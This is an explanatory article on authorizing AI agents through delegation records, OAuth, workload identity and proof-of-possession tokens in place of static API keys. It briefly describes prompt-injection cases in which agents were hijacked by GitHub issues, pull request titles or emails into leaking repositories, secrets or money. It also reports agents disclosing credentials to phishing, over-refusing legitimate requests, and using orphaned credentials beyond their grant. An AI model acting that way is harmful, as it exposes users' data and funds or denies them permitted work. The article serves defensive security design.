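# Delegation records as the basis for AI agent permissions, in place of static credentials

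## Principals, agents, credentials and delegation

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out actions for somebody, such as reading files, changing code, sending messages or placing orders. To do this, it needs access to computer systems, and those systems need a basis for granting it. Often the basis is a static credential, a long-lived secret such as an API key that a developer pastes into the agent's configuration. The key grants access but does not identify who put the agent to work or on what task. The alternative is to record each delegation (who authorized which agent, to do what, until when) and determine the agent's permissions from that record when it acts.

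Most of these ideas are much older than AI agents. They come from research on shared computers, where the same problem arose as soon as one person's program could access another person's files.

### Alice, Bob and their agents

Suppose Alice, a software developer, asks her planner agent to fix a bug. The planner breaks the job into parts and delegates them to other agents. It asks a reader agent to read the design document for the faulty component, and a coding agent to write the fix into the project's source code repository. Bob, who works at the same company, has his own planner, which sends its reading jobs to the same reader agent.

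```
Alice --> Alice's planner --> reader agent   (read the design document)
                          --> coding agent   (write to the repository)

Bob   --> Bob's planner   --> reader agent   (read documents for Bob)
```

Each arrow is a delegation, in which a principal grants part of its authority to an agent and the agent keeps its own identity. A principal is a person, organization or program that can hold authority and answer for its use. The term dates back at least to 1975, when *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, used it for the "unit of accountability" in a computer system. The arrows that lead to the coding agent form a delegation chain, and Alice is the root principal because the chain starts with her. Authority may stay the same or shrink along the chain but may not grow, a rule known as attenuation, so the planner cannot give the coding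 agent access to a repository that Alice never gave the planner access to.

Alice and Bob are clearly principals, but agents are a harder case. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) counts five layers of principals: the human user, the operator, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* (Bucci, Caballero et al.), an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, argues that a program that runs for a few seconds can never be the responsible party. It places responsibility on whoever gave the agent its task, or perhaps on the providers of the model and the tools. The two positions are compatible, because an agent can hold authority under its own name, so that others can see and limit what it does, while responsibility for the result traces back through the chain of delegation to Alice.

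### Authentication and authorization

Saltzer and Schroeder imagine a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a guard at its door. The guard has to know who may enter and needs a reliable way to identify whoever is at the door. Authentication is establishing who the caller is, and authorization is deciding what that caller may do.

When the coding agent contacts the repository, the repository may be able to verify which program is calling but not whether Alice wanted this file changed. Surapani and colleagues argue that a language model's tool call is only a proposal, and that something outside the model must rule on it. The component that intercepts the request and then allows or blocks it is the enforcement point.

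A credential, which is data that the caller presents, is also distinct from the permission it unlocks. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, use "permission" to mean one specific operation that a policy allows, such as writing to one repository. If an administrator edits the policy, the same credential can unlock forty operations instead of one. Zhou and Zhang also distinguish a grant from an approval. Alice makes a grant when she hands part of her authority to the planner under stated conditions, and she gives an approval when she confirms a particular sensitive step, such as the final write to the repository. A permission covers only what it names, so permission for the reader agent to read the design document does not allow it to send the document to an outside service.

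### One request, with a key and with a token

An API key is a string that a service issues to a customer and checks on every call. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity from the US standards agency, points out that such a key does not prove identity and typically gives full access to a service. If Alice puts her key into the planner's configuration, anyone who copies the key can make the same calls. Stolen or misused secrets like this have caused many serious security incidents.

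Giving the planner her password would be worse. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, begins by describing the problems with sharing passwords. The application must store the password and gains access to everything it opens. The owner can shut out one application only by changing the password, which also shuts out all the others. OAuth instead gives the application a separate credential. In Hardt's example, this lets a printing service fetch a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site without receiving the customer's password for that site.

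OAuth divides the work among four roles. Alice is the resource owner, who can grant access. Her planner is the client, the application that wants it. The resource server holds the repository, and an authorization server issues the tokens that the resource server accepts. (In practice her employer may own the repository, and then company policy limits what she can grant.) One request runs as follows:

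1. The planner asks Alice for authorization, preferably by sending her browser to the authorization server.
2. Alice logs in there, so the planner never sees her password, and agrees. The planner receives an authorization grant, a credential that represents her agreement.
3. The planner authenticates itself to the authorization server and presents the grant.
4. The authorization server checks both and issues an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope (the actions and resources covered) and a particular lifetime.
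5. The planner sends its request to the resource server with the token attached.
6. The resource server validates the token and, if it is good, returns the file.

The message in step 5 is short. With invented values it might look like this:

```
GET /repos/billing/invoice.py HTTP/1.1
Host: code.example.com
Authorization: Bearer 7fQ2-xN8k
```

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion standard on bearer tokens, defines one as a token that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. In that respect, a bearer token is no better than an API key. It improves on the key because Alice agreed to it, it can expire within minutes or hours, and it can be limited to part of her access.

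The replies to a failed request show the line between the two kinds of check. If the token has expired, or the issuer has revoked it, the server should answer with error 401. If the token is perfectly valid but its scope is too narrow for the request, the server should answer with error 403. (Confusingly, the official label of 401 is "Unauthorized", although what failed is the credential.)

### Impersonation and delegation

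The planner now has a token, but the coding agent must write the fix. The easiest option is for the planner to pass on whatever credential it got from Alice. If that credential identifies only Alice, the repository cannot distinguish the coding agent's requests from hers.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the standard for trading one token for another, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. When A impersonates B, A receives B's rights within some defined context and is "indistinguishable from B in that context". Under delegation, A keeps a separate identity, and everyone involved understands that A is representing B. The standard allows even impersonation to be limited in scope, in time, or to a single use. An impersonating agent therefore does not necessarily have too much power, but the information about who acted is missing.

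Bucci and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nightclub that admits anyone who knows a member's secret code. If a member tells a friend the code, the club can no longer tell which of them came in, and the member cannot shut the friend out without changing the code they share. Bucci and colleagues conclude that access counts as delegated only if the owner can revoke it separately from every other delegation and its use can be attributed to the party who received it.

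The practical difference appears in the logs. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, reports that services often log an agent's call exactly as they would log the user's own action. That is practitioners' testimony and not a count, but it is easy to see how it comes about. Here are three illustrative log lines for the same write to Alice's repository:

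```
Shared API key:  10:42  key=team-7                       write  invoice.py
Impersonation:   10:42  user=alice                       write  invoice.py
Delegation:      10:42  user=alice  actor=coding-agent   write  invoice.py
```

If the change broke the company's invoices, anyone who ever had a copy of the shared key could have made it. The impersonation line identifies only Alice, who may have been away at the time. The delegation line identifies both the coding agent and the person it was working for.

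Ordinary logs record who did what, to what, and when. Bucci and colleagues argue that where delegation is common, logs also need to record who delegated which permissions, to whom, and when. In their example, a file owner adds a stranger to the file's access list because a colleague asked. The log shows that the owner made the change but doesn't mention the colleague. If the stranger misuses the file, the owner has nobody to hold responsible, and if the colleague later asks for the stranger's removal, the owner has to rely on memory. A delegation record is meant to show that the stranger's access came through the colleague.

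There is fairly wide agreement that agents should have their own credentials. NIST wants each agent to have an identifier and credentials bound to the user or system that operates it, and warns that an agent running under a person's local account impersonates that person. In *Position*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue for extending OAuth and the login standard OpenID Connect with agent-specific credentials, so that services can authenticate a delegation and auditors can trace it. These are only recommendations, and OAuth's token exchange standard lets the authorization server decide whether to issue a token that names both the agent and the party it acts for.

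### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Once the coding agent has its own identity, somebody has to decide how much it may do. The classic answer is the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should have only the privileges that the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder give two main reasons for it. Narrow privileges limit the damage from an accident or error, and they shorten the list of programs that an investigator must examine after a misuse. For Alice's bug, the reader agent needs only to read one document and the coding agent needs only to write to one repository, so neither should have access to the payroll.

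A developer can work out in advance which privileges conventional software needs, because the code specifies how the program does its job. An agent decides how to do its job while it is running. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that can process a set of records locally or send them to a hosted service. Both plans achieve the goal, but the second discloses the records to another party and so needs a permission that the first does not. The least privilege the agent needs therefore depends on a plan that may not exist yet when Alice grants permission.

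Narrow privileges also do not prevent a program from using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has no right to it. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* gives the standard account of this failure, a "nearly true story" from the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there was stored in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing file was in SYSX too. A user learned its name and gave it as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the billing data was lost.

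No part had malfunctioned, and Hardy shows that the obvious repairs all fail. The compiler cannot refuse to write outside the user's own directory, because users have good reasons to ask for that. It cannot refuse all writes to SYSX, because some users have legitimate access there. Banning writes to the billing file by name would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one should apply to a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority.

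The reader agent is in the same position as the compiler because it works for both Alice's planner and Bob's. If it has standing access to both users' documents, Bob's planner can request Alice's design document, and the document server will allow it because the reader is properly authenticated and has permission to open the file. This can happen by accident if the request contains the wrong file name.

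This can happen to agents in ways that it could not happen to the compiler. As Surapani and colleagues note, an agent's choice of action is probabilistic and depends on the text it reads, so the misleading request can arrive inside a document or an email. In their example, a user lets an agent summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that asks for a payment. The agent passes the job to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and sends the money. The tool has authenticated its caller correctly but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the payment.

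### Access lists and capabilities

A system can store authority with the service or with the caller. With an access control list, the service keeps a list for each object of the principals who may use it, and checks the caller's proven identity against that list. With a capability, the caller holds what Saltzer and Schroeder call an "unforgeable ticket", which names an object and proves the presenter's right to use it. The service then checks for proof that somebody authorized the request instead of checking who the caller is.

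Hardy's remedy for the compiler was the capability, which both identifies a file and permits writing to it. The compiler would hold one for its statistics file, and each user would supply one for the debugging file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not get the compiler to write to it just by naming it. The same arrangement would protect Alice's design document. The reader agent would have no standing access and would use only the capabilities supplied with each job, and Bob's planner has none for the document to supply. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, prove in a formal model that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different.

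Capabilities also make authority easier to delegate. Under an access list, the planner would need Alice or an administrator to add the coding agent to the repository's list, and Bucci and colleagues observe that when the owner is away, people tend to share their login instead. The holder of a capability can delegate without waiting for anyone. But capabilities depend on a secret, either the token itself or a signing key, and according to the same draft, nobody knows whether an agent built on a language model can keep a secret from someone who asks for it cleverly enough.

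Capabilities are also weaker when they are broad. If one capability covers many resources, its holder must specify the resource in each request, so naming a resource is again separate from having permission to use it. A bearer token whose scope is only "files.read" has this problem, because the reader agent carries it like a capability but picks the file by name, much as the Tymshare compiler did.

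A delegation record can work with either arrangement. When the coding agent tries to write the fix, the repository can look up a stored record linking the coding agent to the planner and the planner to Alice, or it can verify a signed copy of that chain presented by the coding agent.

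## What goes wrong when agents hold static credentials

Suppose Alice skips delegation and gives the coding agent an API key that her team already shares, team-7. Bob's agents use the same key, and so does a script that builds the company's software every night. The agent reaches the repository through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. Alice pastes the key into the settings for an MCP server, the program that makes the calls to the repository. With invented values, the file might look like this:

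```
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "code-repository": {
      "command": "repo-server",
      "env": { "REPO_API_KEY": "team-7-x9Kq2" }
    }
  }
}
```

The setup takes a minute, and the agent can now fix the bug. The key also lets the agent, and anyone else who has it, do much more.

### What the shared key allows

The repository accepts team-7 from anyone who sends it, and keys tend to end up in more places than their owners expect. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), by GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, analyzed data that the self-spreading malware Shai-Hulud 2 had collected from 6,943 machines. The data contained 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell profiles, build outputs and tool caches. If Alice deleted team-7 from the agent's settings, other copies would probably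 remain on her laptop.

Calls made with any copy of the credential look the same in the repository's log, so an investigator would need other clues, such as the caller's network address.

The key also gives the agent more access than the task requires. Alice wants one fix in one repository, but team-7 opens all of the team's repositories. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack that used this kind of excess access. An attacker posted a malicious issue (normally a bug report or request) in a public GitHub repository. An agent connected to GitHub through MCP read the issue, then read private repositories and published their contents in a public pull request, a proposed code change that anyone could view. The agent's single token covered every repository its user could reach. A token for the public repository alone would not have opened the private ones.

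Alice's bug may take an hour to fix, but the team-7 credential will keep working until somebody cancels it. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and over 64% still worked. The secrets had all appeared in public code, so their owners had more reason than most to replace them.

Cancelling a shared key is hard, though, because Alice cannot shut out only the coding agent. Bob's agents and the nightly build would also stop unless somebody first gave each of them a replacement. GitGuardian thinks so many old secrets survive because teams have copied them into build systems, container images and several repositories, and leaving them active is the only option that won't break anything. That explanation is plausible, but the retest measured only whether the secrets worked, not why their owners had kept them.

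Some of these problems arise only because the key is shared. Alice could create a separate key for the coding agent, limit it to one repository and set an expiry date, if the service allows this. She could then cancel it without affecting Bob. GitHub offers "fine-grained" tokens for this purpose, but they seem to be less common than the ordinary kind. GitGuardian counted 104 fine-grained tokens and 581 ordinary personal access tokens among the validated credentials from the Shai-Hulud 2 data. Even a narrow key would work for anyone who copied it, and it would not record that Alice gave the job to the planner, which passed it to the coding agent.

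### Why agents are risky holders of secrets

Ordinary scripts have held API keys for decades, but an agent, unlike a nightly build script, may change what it does because of a sentence in a bug report. Ganesan describes a 2026 attack called Comment and Control, in which a crafted pull request title hijacked several coding agents that ran in automated build systems. The agents leaked secrets from their environment through the site that hosted the code. In other attacks of this period, safeguards inside the agent did not always help, because the contents of a repository could switch them off.

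An agent can also fall for phishing. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested whether deceptive messages could get agents to disclose credentials, and every model disclosed some. When agents had explicit directions, the models leaked credentials in 19.9% to 76.7% of cases. They leaked less when they worked more autonomously, but they also refused far more legitimate requests. The leak rate of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, while its false refusal rate rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. A model that refuses most legitimate logins is not much use to Alice, so the model's caution doesn't look like a sufficient defence.

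Credentials also leak through logs. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. They searched the text and code for credentials, then ran the suspicious skills in a sandbox with fake credentials. Of the 1,371 issues they attributed to careless developers, 1,007 involved exposure through logs and other output. A developer adds a line that prints a token while testing and forgets to remove it. In an ordinary program the output might sit unread in a terminal, but agent software adds it to the model's context, so anyone who can talk to the agent can ask for the token. One skill for Google Workspace printed both an access token and a refresh token, which an application uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again.

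Agents sometimes publish secrets themselves. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) scanned posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings from 101 agents that matched the pattern of an API key. Some of these strings may be fakes or examples.

Finally, an agent can find credentials that nobody meant to give it. NIST warns that an agent trying to finish its job may come across orphaned credentials, which no longer have an active owner, and use them to gain more access. It gives no example, but attackers have already used agents to search for credentials. In 2025, according to Ganesan, malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool, used AI command-line tools already installed on developers' machines to look for secrets. The attackers collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines.

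### Personal logins and local accounts

In its August 2026 post on agent identity, NIST describes the use of API keys as one of several bad habits that have returned with AI agents. NIST based the post on public comments and conversations with people in the field, so it offers informed opinion but no counts.

Credential sharing is the practice of giving an agent one's own personal or work login. NIST considers this a harder problem for consumer services than for companies. A company can register its agents and issue them credentials, but an online shop has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to distinguish it from the customer. NIST expects people to keep sharing logins until the secure method is also the easy one. It also warns that an agent could ask for a password through elicitation, an MCP feature for requesting more information from the user during a task. The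 protocol's guidance is against using elicitation for sensitive information.

Developers also run agents on their computers under their own accounts. If Alice does this, removing team-7 from the settings file may achieve little, because the coding agent can still read whatever else her account can read, often including SSH keys and cloud logins. Her employer will also struggle to keep a central list of such agents. NIST accepts that developers will keep working this way and suggests confining the agent to a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container.

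NIST adds that a company can replace all its API keys and still grant too much access, because many modern systems assign permissions through broad roles. Asking a person to approve every step does not solve this either, because people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading them.

### How many secrets leak

Recent counts cover quite different things, and some come from companies with a product to sell. Two concern MCP servers. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, ran a pattern-matching scanner over the code of servers in the public MCP registry. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested running servers reachable from the internet.

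| Who counted | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian, a vendor | Public GitHub commits in 2025 | 28.65 million new secrets |
| GitGuardian, a vendor | MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025 | 24,008 secrets, 2,117 of them working |
| Chen and colleagues, mostly university researchers | 17,022 agent skills, a 10% sample of one marketplace in February 2026 | 520 skills with leaks, 107 of them with credentials written into the skill |
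| Kraishan, a university researcher | Code of 14,353 MCP servers in August 2026 | 99 servers flagged for insecure secrets |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 internet-facing MCP servers in July 2026 | 91.8% without OAuth |

GitGuardian's count of leaked secrets rose by 34% in a year, but the number of public commits (saved changes to code) rose by 43%. Secrets per commit therefore fell, and the total grew because people wrote more code. Secrets for AI services grew faster than the total, rising 81% to about 1.28 million.

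AI coding tools may have contributed to leaks of secrets for part of 2025. Over the full year, GitGuardian found a secret in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. For much of the year, Claude Code's commits were about twice as long as human ones, so each had more room for a mistake. By December, its leak rate had fallen to roughly the human level.

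All these totals depend on the detector. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi et al., 2026) notes that GitGuardian's counts vary with how it defines a secret and handles duplicates, and that a detected secret may no longer work. GitGuardian first reported 23.8 million secrets for 2024, then reran its older data through a better filter for false positives. The 34% increase implies a revised 2024 figure of about 21.4 million.

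Kraishan checked a sample of scanner findings by hand and judged only 16 of the 42 findings about secrets to be real. Correcting for this lowers the share of servers with secrets in their code from 0.69% to 0.26%. This low rate is compatible with the 24,008 secrets found in MCP configuration files, because Kraishan scanned the code of people who publish servers, and keys usually sit in the settings of people who use them. GitGuardian partly blames the setup guides for popular servers, which tell users to paste a key or a database password straight into the settings file.

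Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. This is a better guide to the use of static keys than the figure of 91.8% without OAuth, because a server without OAuth may have no authentication at all.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

Replacing API keys with OAuth tokens does not solve these problems if the tokens are broad and last a long time. A theft in August 2025 is a clear example. It involved Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot, which companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of these companies had used OAuth to connect Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept customer records, much as Alice can authorize her planner.

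An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to a company notice quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's article *Salesloft*. The intruder downloaded code and added a guest user, and later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.

Google's investigation of the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found that the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker then searched the data for more credentials, including passwords and keys for Amazon's cloud. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organizations.

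One of them was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), which published a detailed timeline. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account at 22:14 UTC on 12 August and listed the types of records there. Over the next few days the attacker counted records, studied how support staff handled cases and looked up how many requests the system would allow. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide it. Cloudflare pieced the events together from the remaining logs.

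Some Cloudflare customers had pasted credentials into their support cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen case text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign of misuse. Salesloft and Salesforce had revoked every active Drift token on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not hear about the theft until 23 August.

The stolen tokens worked from the attacker's rented servers just as they had from Drift's, so the attacker did not have to trick the chatbot or exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The tokens also allowed far more access than Drift's job seems to have required. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company, which hardly requires exporting every support case in bulk. Short-lived access tokens would not have been enough to end the access, because the attacker also had refresh tokens.

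Delegation still had advantages over a shared password. Salesloft and Salesforce could cut off Drift without changing any employee's login, and investigators knew to look for activity under the Drift connection. But the attacker's queries came through the same connection, so investigators had to pick them out by network address and the software that sent them.

### The case for static keys

Developers have sensible reasons to use API keys. NIST acknowledges that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a trial version of an agent running. Nobody has to register an application, run an authorization server or write code to renew tokens. The risk can also be small. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of working secrets have little impact, such as tokens for a test environment. If team-7 gave access only to a practice repository of invented invoices, a full delegation system would probably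 not be worth setting up.

Some services accept only static credentials. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, call static API keys an "antipattern for agent identity", but they still allow an agent to obtain a second credential for an older or proprietary system that cannot accept the agent's main one. Their document is an individual draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, and has no standing as a standard. The current version, 03, dates from July 2026 and expires on 7 January 2027. Ganesan makes a similar exception in a proposed system for agents, which nobody has fully built yet. In that system, a separate component would fetch and use the old-style token so that the model never received it.

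### What vaults and rotation fix

A vault is a service that stores secrets in one place and controls which programs can use them. In a simple setup, the vault gives the key to the program when it starts. This keeps the key out of the source code but leaves it where the agent can read it. Kasselman and colleagues set a stricter rule, that the language model must not have access to any credentials. Kenney and colleagues, who work for a company with its own vault product, describe one way to meet it:

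```
coding agent --> vault boundary --> code.example.com
(no key)         (adds the key)     (checks the key)
```

The agent asks to use a named connection, such as "repository". A trusted component outside the agent adds the key to the outgoing request, but only if it is going to the service the key belongs to.

In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran 16 checks on this product, and all of them passed. A call to GitHub succeeded although the code that made it contained no key. They looked for the key in environment variables and the usual files, and sent requests to three services that repeat back whatever they receive, but did not find it. One connection, to an economic data service, failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request, but nothing leaked. This was a small test of one product by its makers. It did not cover redirects, which might carry a key to the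 wrong server, or a standard set of prompt injection attacks.

Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that the vault leaves some risks in place. They scored each threat out of 25 by their own judgement of its likelihood and impact. With the vault, the score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The score for instructions hidden in documents fell only from 25 to 12, and the score for a key with too much access only from 20 to 15. If a malicious document causes Alice's coding agent to overwrite another project's repository, the vault will still add team-7 to that request.

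Rotation means regularly replacing a secret so that stolen copies stop working. A vault makes this easier because programs can fetch the new secret from one place, and GitGuardian recommends using the two together. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare began to replace the secrets for its Salesforce integrations every week. Weekly rotation might have been too slow to prevent that theft, since the attacker went from first login to export in less than five days. A company can shorten the interval further by using credentials that last only minutes, which each agent obtains by proving its identity when it runs.

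Rotating a key does not narrow what it can do, so every new version of the team-7 key would still open all of the team's repositories. Rotation also doesn't show who asked for the work. The vault's log might show that the coding agent used the repository connection at 10:42, but somebody would have to record separately that the agent was working for Alice.

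## How an agent proves its identity without a stored secret

A delegation record can link the coding agent to Alice's planner and the planner to Alice, but those links are useless if any program can impersonate the coding agent. The repository needs a way to check that its caller is the agent in the record.

Giving each agent its own key would only partly solve this, since a copied key works for anyone. The IETF's *Workload Identity* (2025), a draft on current practice, describes an alternative that many computing platforms already offer. The platform runs the program, so it has its own information about what the program is and where it is running. It can put this information into a signed credential and hand it to the program, which needs no secret beforehand. The result is a workload identity. (A workload is any running program, such as a container or a build job, and an AI agent counts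 as one.)

### Workload identity step by step

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a set of open specifications for workload identity, and SPIRE is open-source software that implements them. A SPIFFE ID looks like a web address. It names a workload within a trust domain, which is a group of systems that rely on the same issuer. The coding agent's ID might be:

```
spiffe://example.com/billing-team/coding-agent
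```

Suppose the coding agent runs in a container on one of the company's cloud servers. SPIRE consists of a central server, which issues identities, and a helper program on each machine. (SPIRE's own name for the helper is "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.) The coding agent gets its identity as follows:

1. An administrator registers the SPIFFE ID with the central server, along with the conditions that a program must meet to receive it. For example, the program must run in the "billing" part of the container cluster, under the service account "coding-agent".
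2. When the machine starts, the helper proves to the central server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
3. The coding agent starts and requests an identity from the helper over a local connection. It presents no password or key.
4. The helper finds out from the operating system which process opened the connection, and from the container platform where that process is running.
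5. If the results match the conditions, the coding agent receives a private key and a certificate that ties the key to its SPIFFE ID. The central server has signed the certificate.
6. The certificate expires soon, by default after an hour. The helper fetches a new one, with a new key, before that happens.

Checking the machine and the process this way is called attestation. SPIFFE also allows credentials that are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are short pieces of signed text. One kind, the JWT-SVID, is only a bearer token.

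This arrangement keeps secrets out of the coding agent's configuration, but others can still obtain the agent's identity. Anyone who steals the central server's signing key can create any identity in the trust domain. If an administrator writes the conditions too loosely, for example by requiring only that the program run in the "billing" part of the cluster, a logging tool there could obtain the coding agent's identity too. Anyone who controls the machine, or is allowed to start containers under the agent's service account, can also get a genuine certificate.

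Attestation also does not show that an agent is behaving well. If the coding agent starts following instructions in a malicious document, it can still renew its certificate, because it is the same program running in the same place.

### The AIMS draft

The IETF is working out how to apply workload identity to AI agents. Its Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, originally an individual proposal, as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, which is still not a standard.

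AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System. The draft describes how existing protocols can fit together in layers, from the agent's identifier up through credentials and authentication to authorization and monitoring, without defining new ones. In the July 2026 version, Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier, which may be a SPIFFE ID, and a credential that ties it to a cryptographic key. The credential must have an expiry time and should be short-lived. The draft calls static API keys an antipattern partly because they lack these properties.

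Before issuing or renewing a credential, the system assesses the agent's "posture", meaning the state of its software and surroundings. The evidence might come from a security chip, the container platform or a measurement of the software, and a risky deployment may require several kinds. If a renewal check shows that somebody has altered the coding agent's software since the last check, the issuer can refuse the next certificate or make it expire sooner.

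The draft doesn't require any particular evidence, though. Two companies could follow it while one inspects the software closely and the other checks only which server the software runs on. An outside service might not be able to tell the difference unless the credential includes details of the check.

*Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares AIMS with two separate proposals for agent authorization, both named AAuth. Some of the specifications that AIMS builds on are unfinished too. Slides from the IETF's 126th meeting, in July 2026, list the WIMSE documents on identifiers, credentials and proof tokens as drafts.

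### Why a stolen token can fail

The coding agent's certificate is not secret, since the agent shows it to every system it contacts. To use the certificate, the agent must also give proof of possession, which shows that it holds the matching private key without revealing the key.

One method is mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, the coding agent and the repository both present certificates, and each signs data from the current connection with its private key. A thief who has copied only the certificate can't produce the signature, and a signature recorded from an earlier connection won't work because the data is different each time.

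Mutual TLS protects a single connection, but many networks have a proxy or gateway that ends one connection and opens another. The repository would then see the proxy's certificate instead of the coding agent's. In that case, Kasselman and colleagues recommend a proof that travels with the request itself.

OAuth has a method of this kind called DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession. The agent creates a pair of keys, one private and one public, and sends the public key when it requests an access token. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of that key into the token or keeps it on file. For every later request, the agent signs a new proof. With invented values, a request and the main contents of its proof might look like this:

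```
GET /repos/billing/invoice.py HTTP/1.1
Host: code.example.com
Authorization: DPoP 7fQ2-xN8k
DPoP: eyJ0eXAiOiJkcG9w...

Contents of the proof:
{
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "https://code.example.com/repos/billing/invoice.py",
  "iat": 1796480520,
  "jti": "b81c04e7",
  "ath": "(hash of the access token)"
}
```

The proof covers the type of request, the address, the time, a unique number and the token. The repository checks the signature, then checks that the key that verifies it matches the fingerprint for the token. Duende Software's *Proof of “Possession”* explains that a thief who has only the token cannot use it.

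Tying tokens to a key would have made the Drift theft harder, because the tokens would have failed on the attacker's rented servers unless the attacker had also copied the keys. That could have happened, since Drift might have stored the keys next to the tokens. Kasselman and colleagues suggest using a security chip where available, which can prevent the keys from being copied. An intruder on the machine may still be able to make the chip sign requests.

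An attacker who intercepts both a token and its proof could also try to resend the request. Services limit this by accepting each proof only for a short time and, in some cases, only once. DPoP doesn't cover the request body, so a malicious proxy could change what the coding agent writes to the file. One WIMSE method, based on HTTP Message Signatures, signs a digest of the body, which would expose the change.

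### Logging in to outside services

The coding agent's certificate is useful inside the company, where systems rely on the same issuer, but an outside service has no reason to accept it. Under federation, the service accepts identities from a particular issuer, on conditions the customer sets.

Suppose the team's nightly build runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, and sends code to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for review. The usual approach is to store an Anthropic API key in the build's settings. Anthropic's *Use WIF with GitHub Actions*, a guide to workload identity federation, describes how to do without one:

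1. An administrator registers GitHub as an issuer in the company's Anthropic account and writes a rule for which builds may log in.
2. The build requests an identity token from GitHub. GitHub issues one only if the build's configuration allows it.
3. The build sends the token to Anthropic, which checks it against the rule.
4. If the token passes, Anthropic returns a short-lived access token for Claude.

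The most important part of GitHub's token is the subject. For code on the main branch of the billing repository, it would be `repo:example/billing:ref:refs/heads/main`. A build started by a pull request has a different subject, `repo:example/billing:pull_request`. A rule that matches only the main branch therefore rejects these builds, a useful precaution because attackers have hijacked coding agents through pull request titles. A rule that accepts all the company's repositories would be much weaker.

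Other platforms offer the same thing, including Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for developers and added it in November 2026. Trigger.dev's tokens expire after five minutes, and a customer withdraws access by changing the rule at the receiving service, according to *Workload identity (OIDC)* (Arderne, 2026). The team could then cut off its nightly build without hunting for copies of a key.

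### The Workload Authorization Grant

Writing rules by hand is manageable for a few builds but less so for a platform that hosts many agents. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes companies that set up an agent for each chat channel, repository or pipeline. The employee who creates an agent usually isn't allowed to arrange credentials at the services it will use, so nobody does, and all the agents share one credential.

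The Workload Authorization Grant (WAG) is a proposed way to give each agent its own access to a service. An administrator configures the service's authorization server once, to accept grants from the company's issuer on the agent platform. The server and the issuer don't need to share a secret, because the server can look up the issuer's public keys. After that, employees can create agents without registering them with the service. When an agent needs access, the platform signs a grant for it, and the agent exchanges the grant for an ordinary OAuth access token.

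A grant for the coding agent, modelled on Carleton's example, might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://example-co.agents.platform.example",
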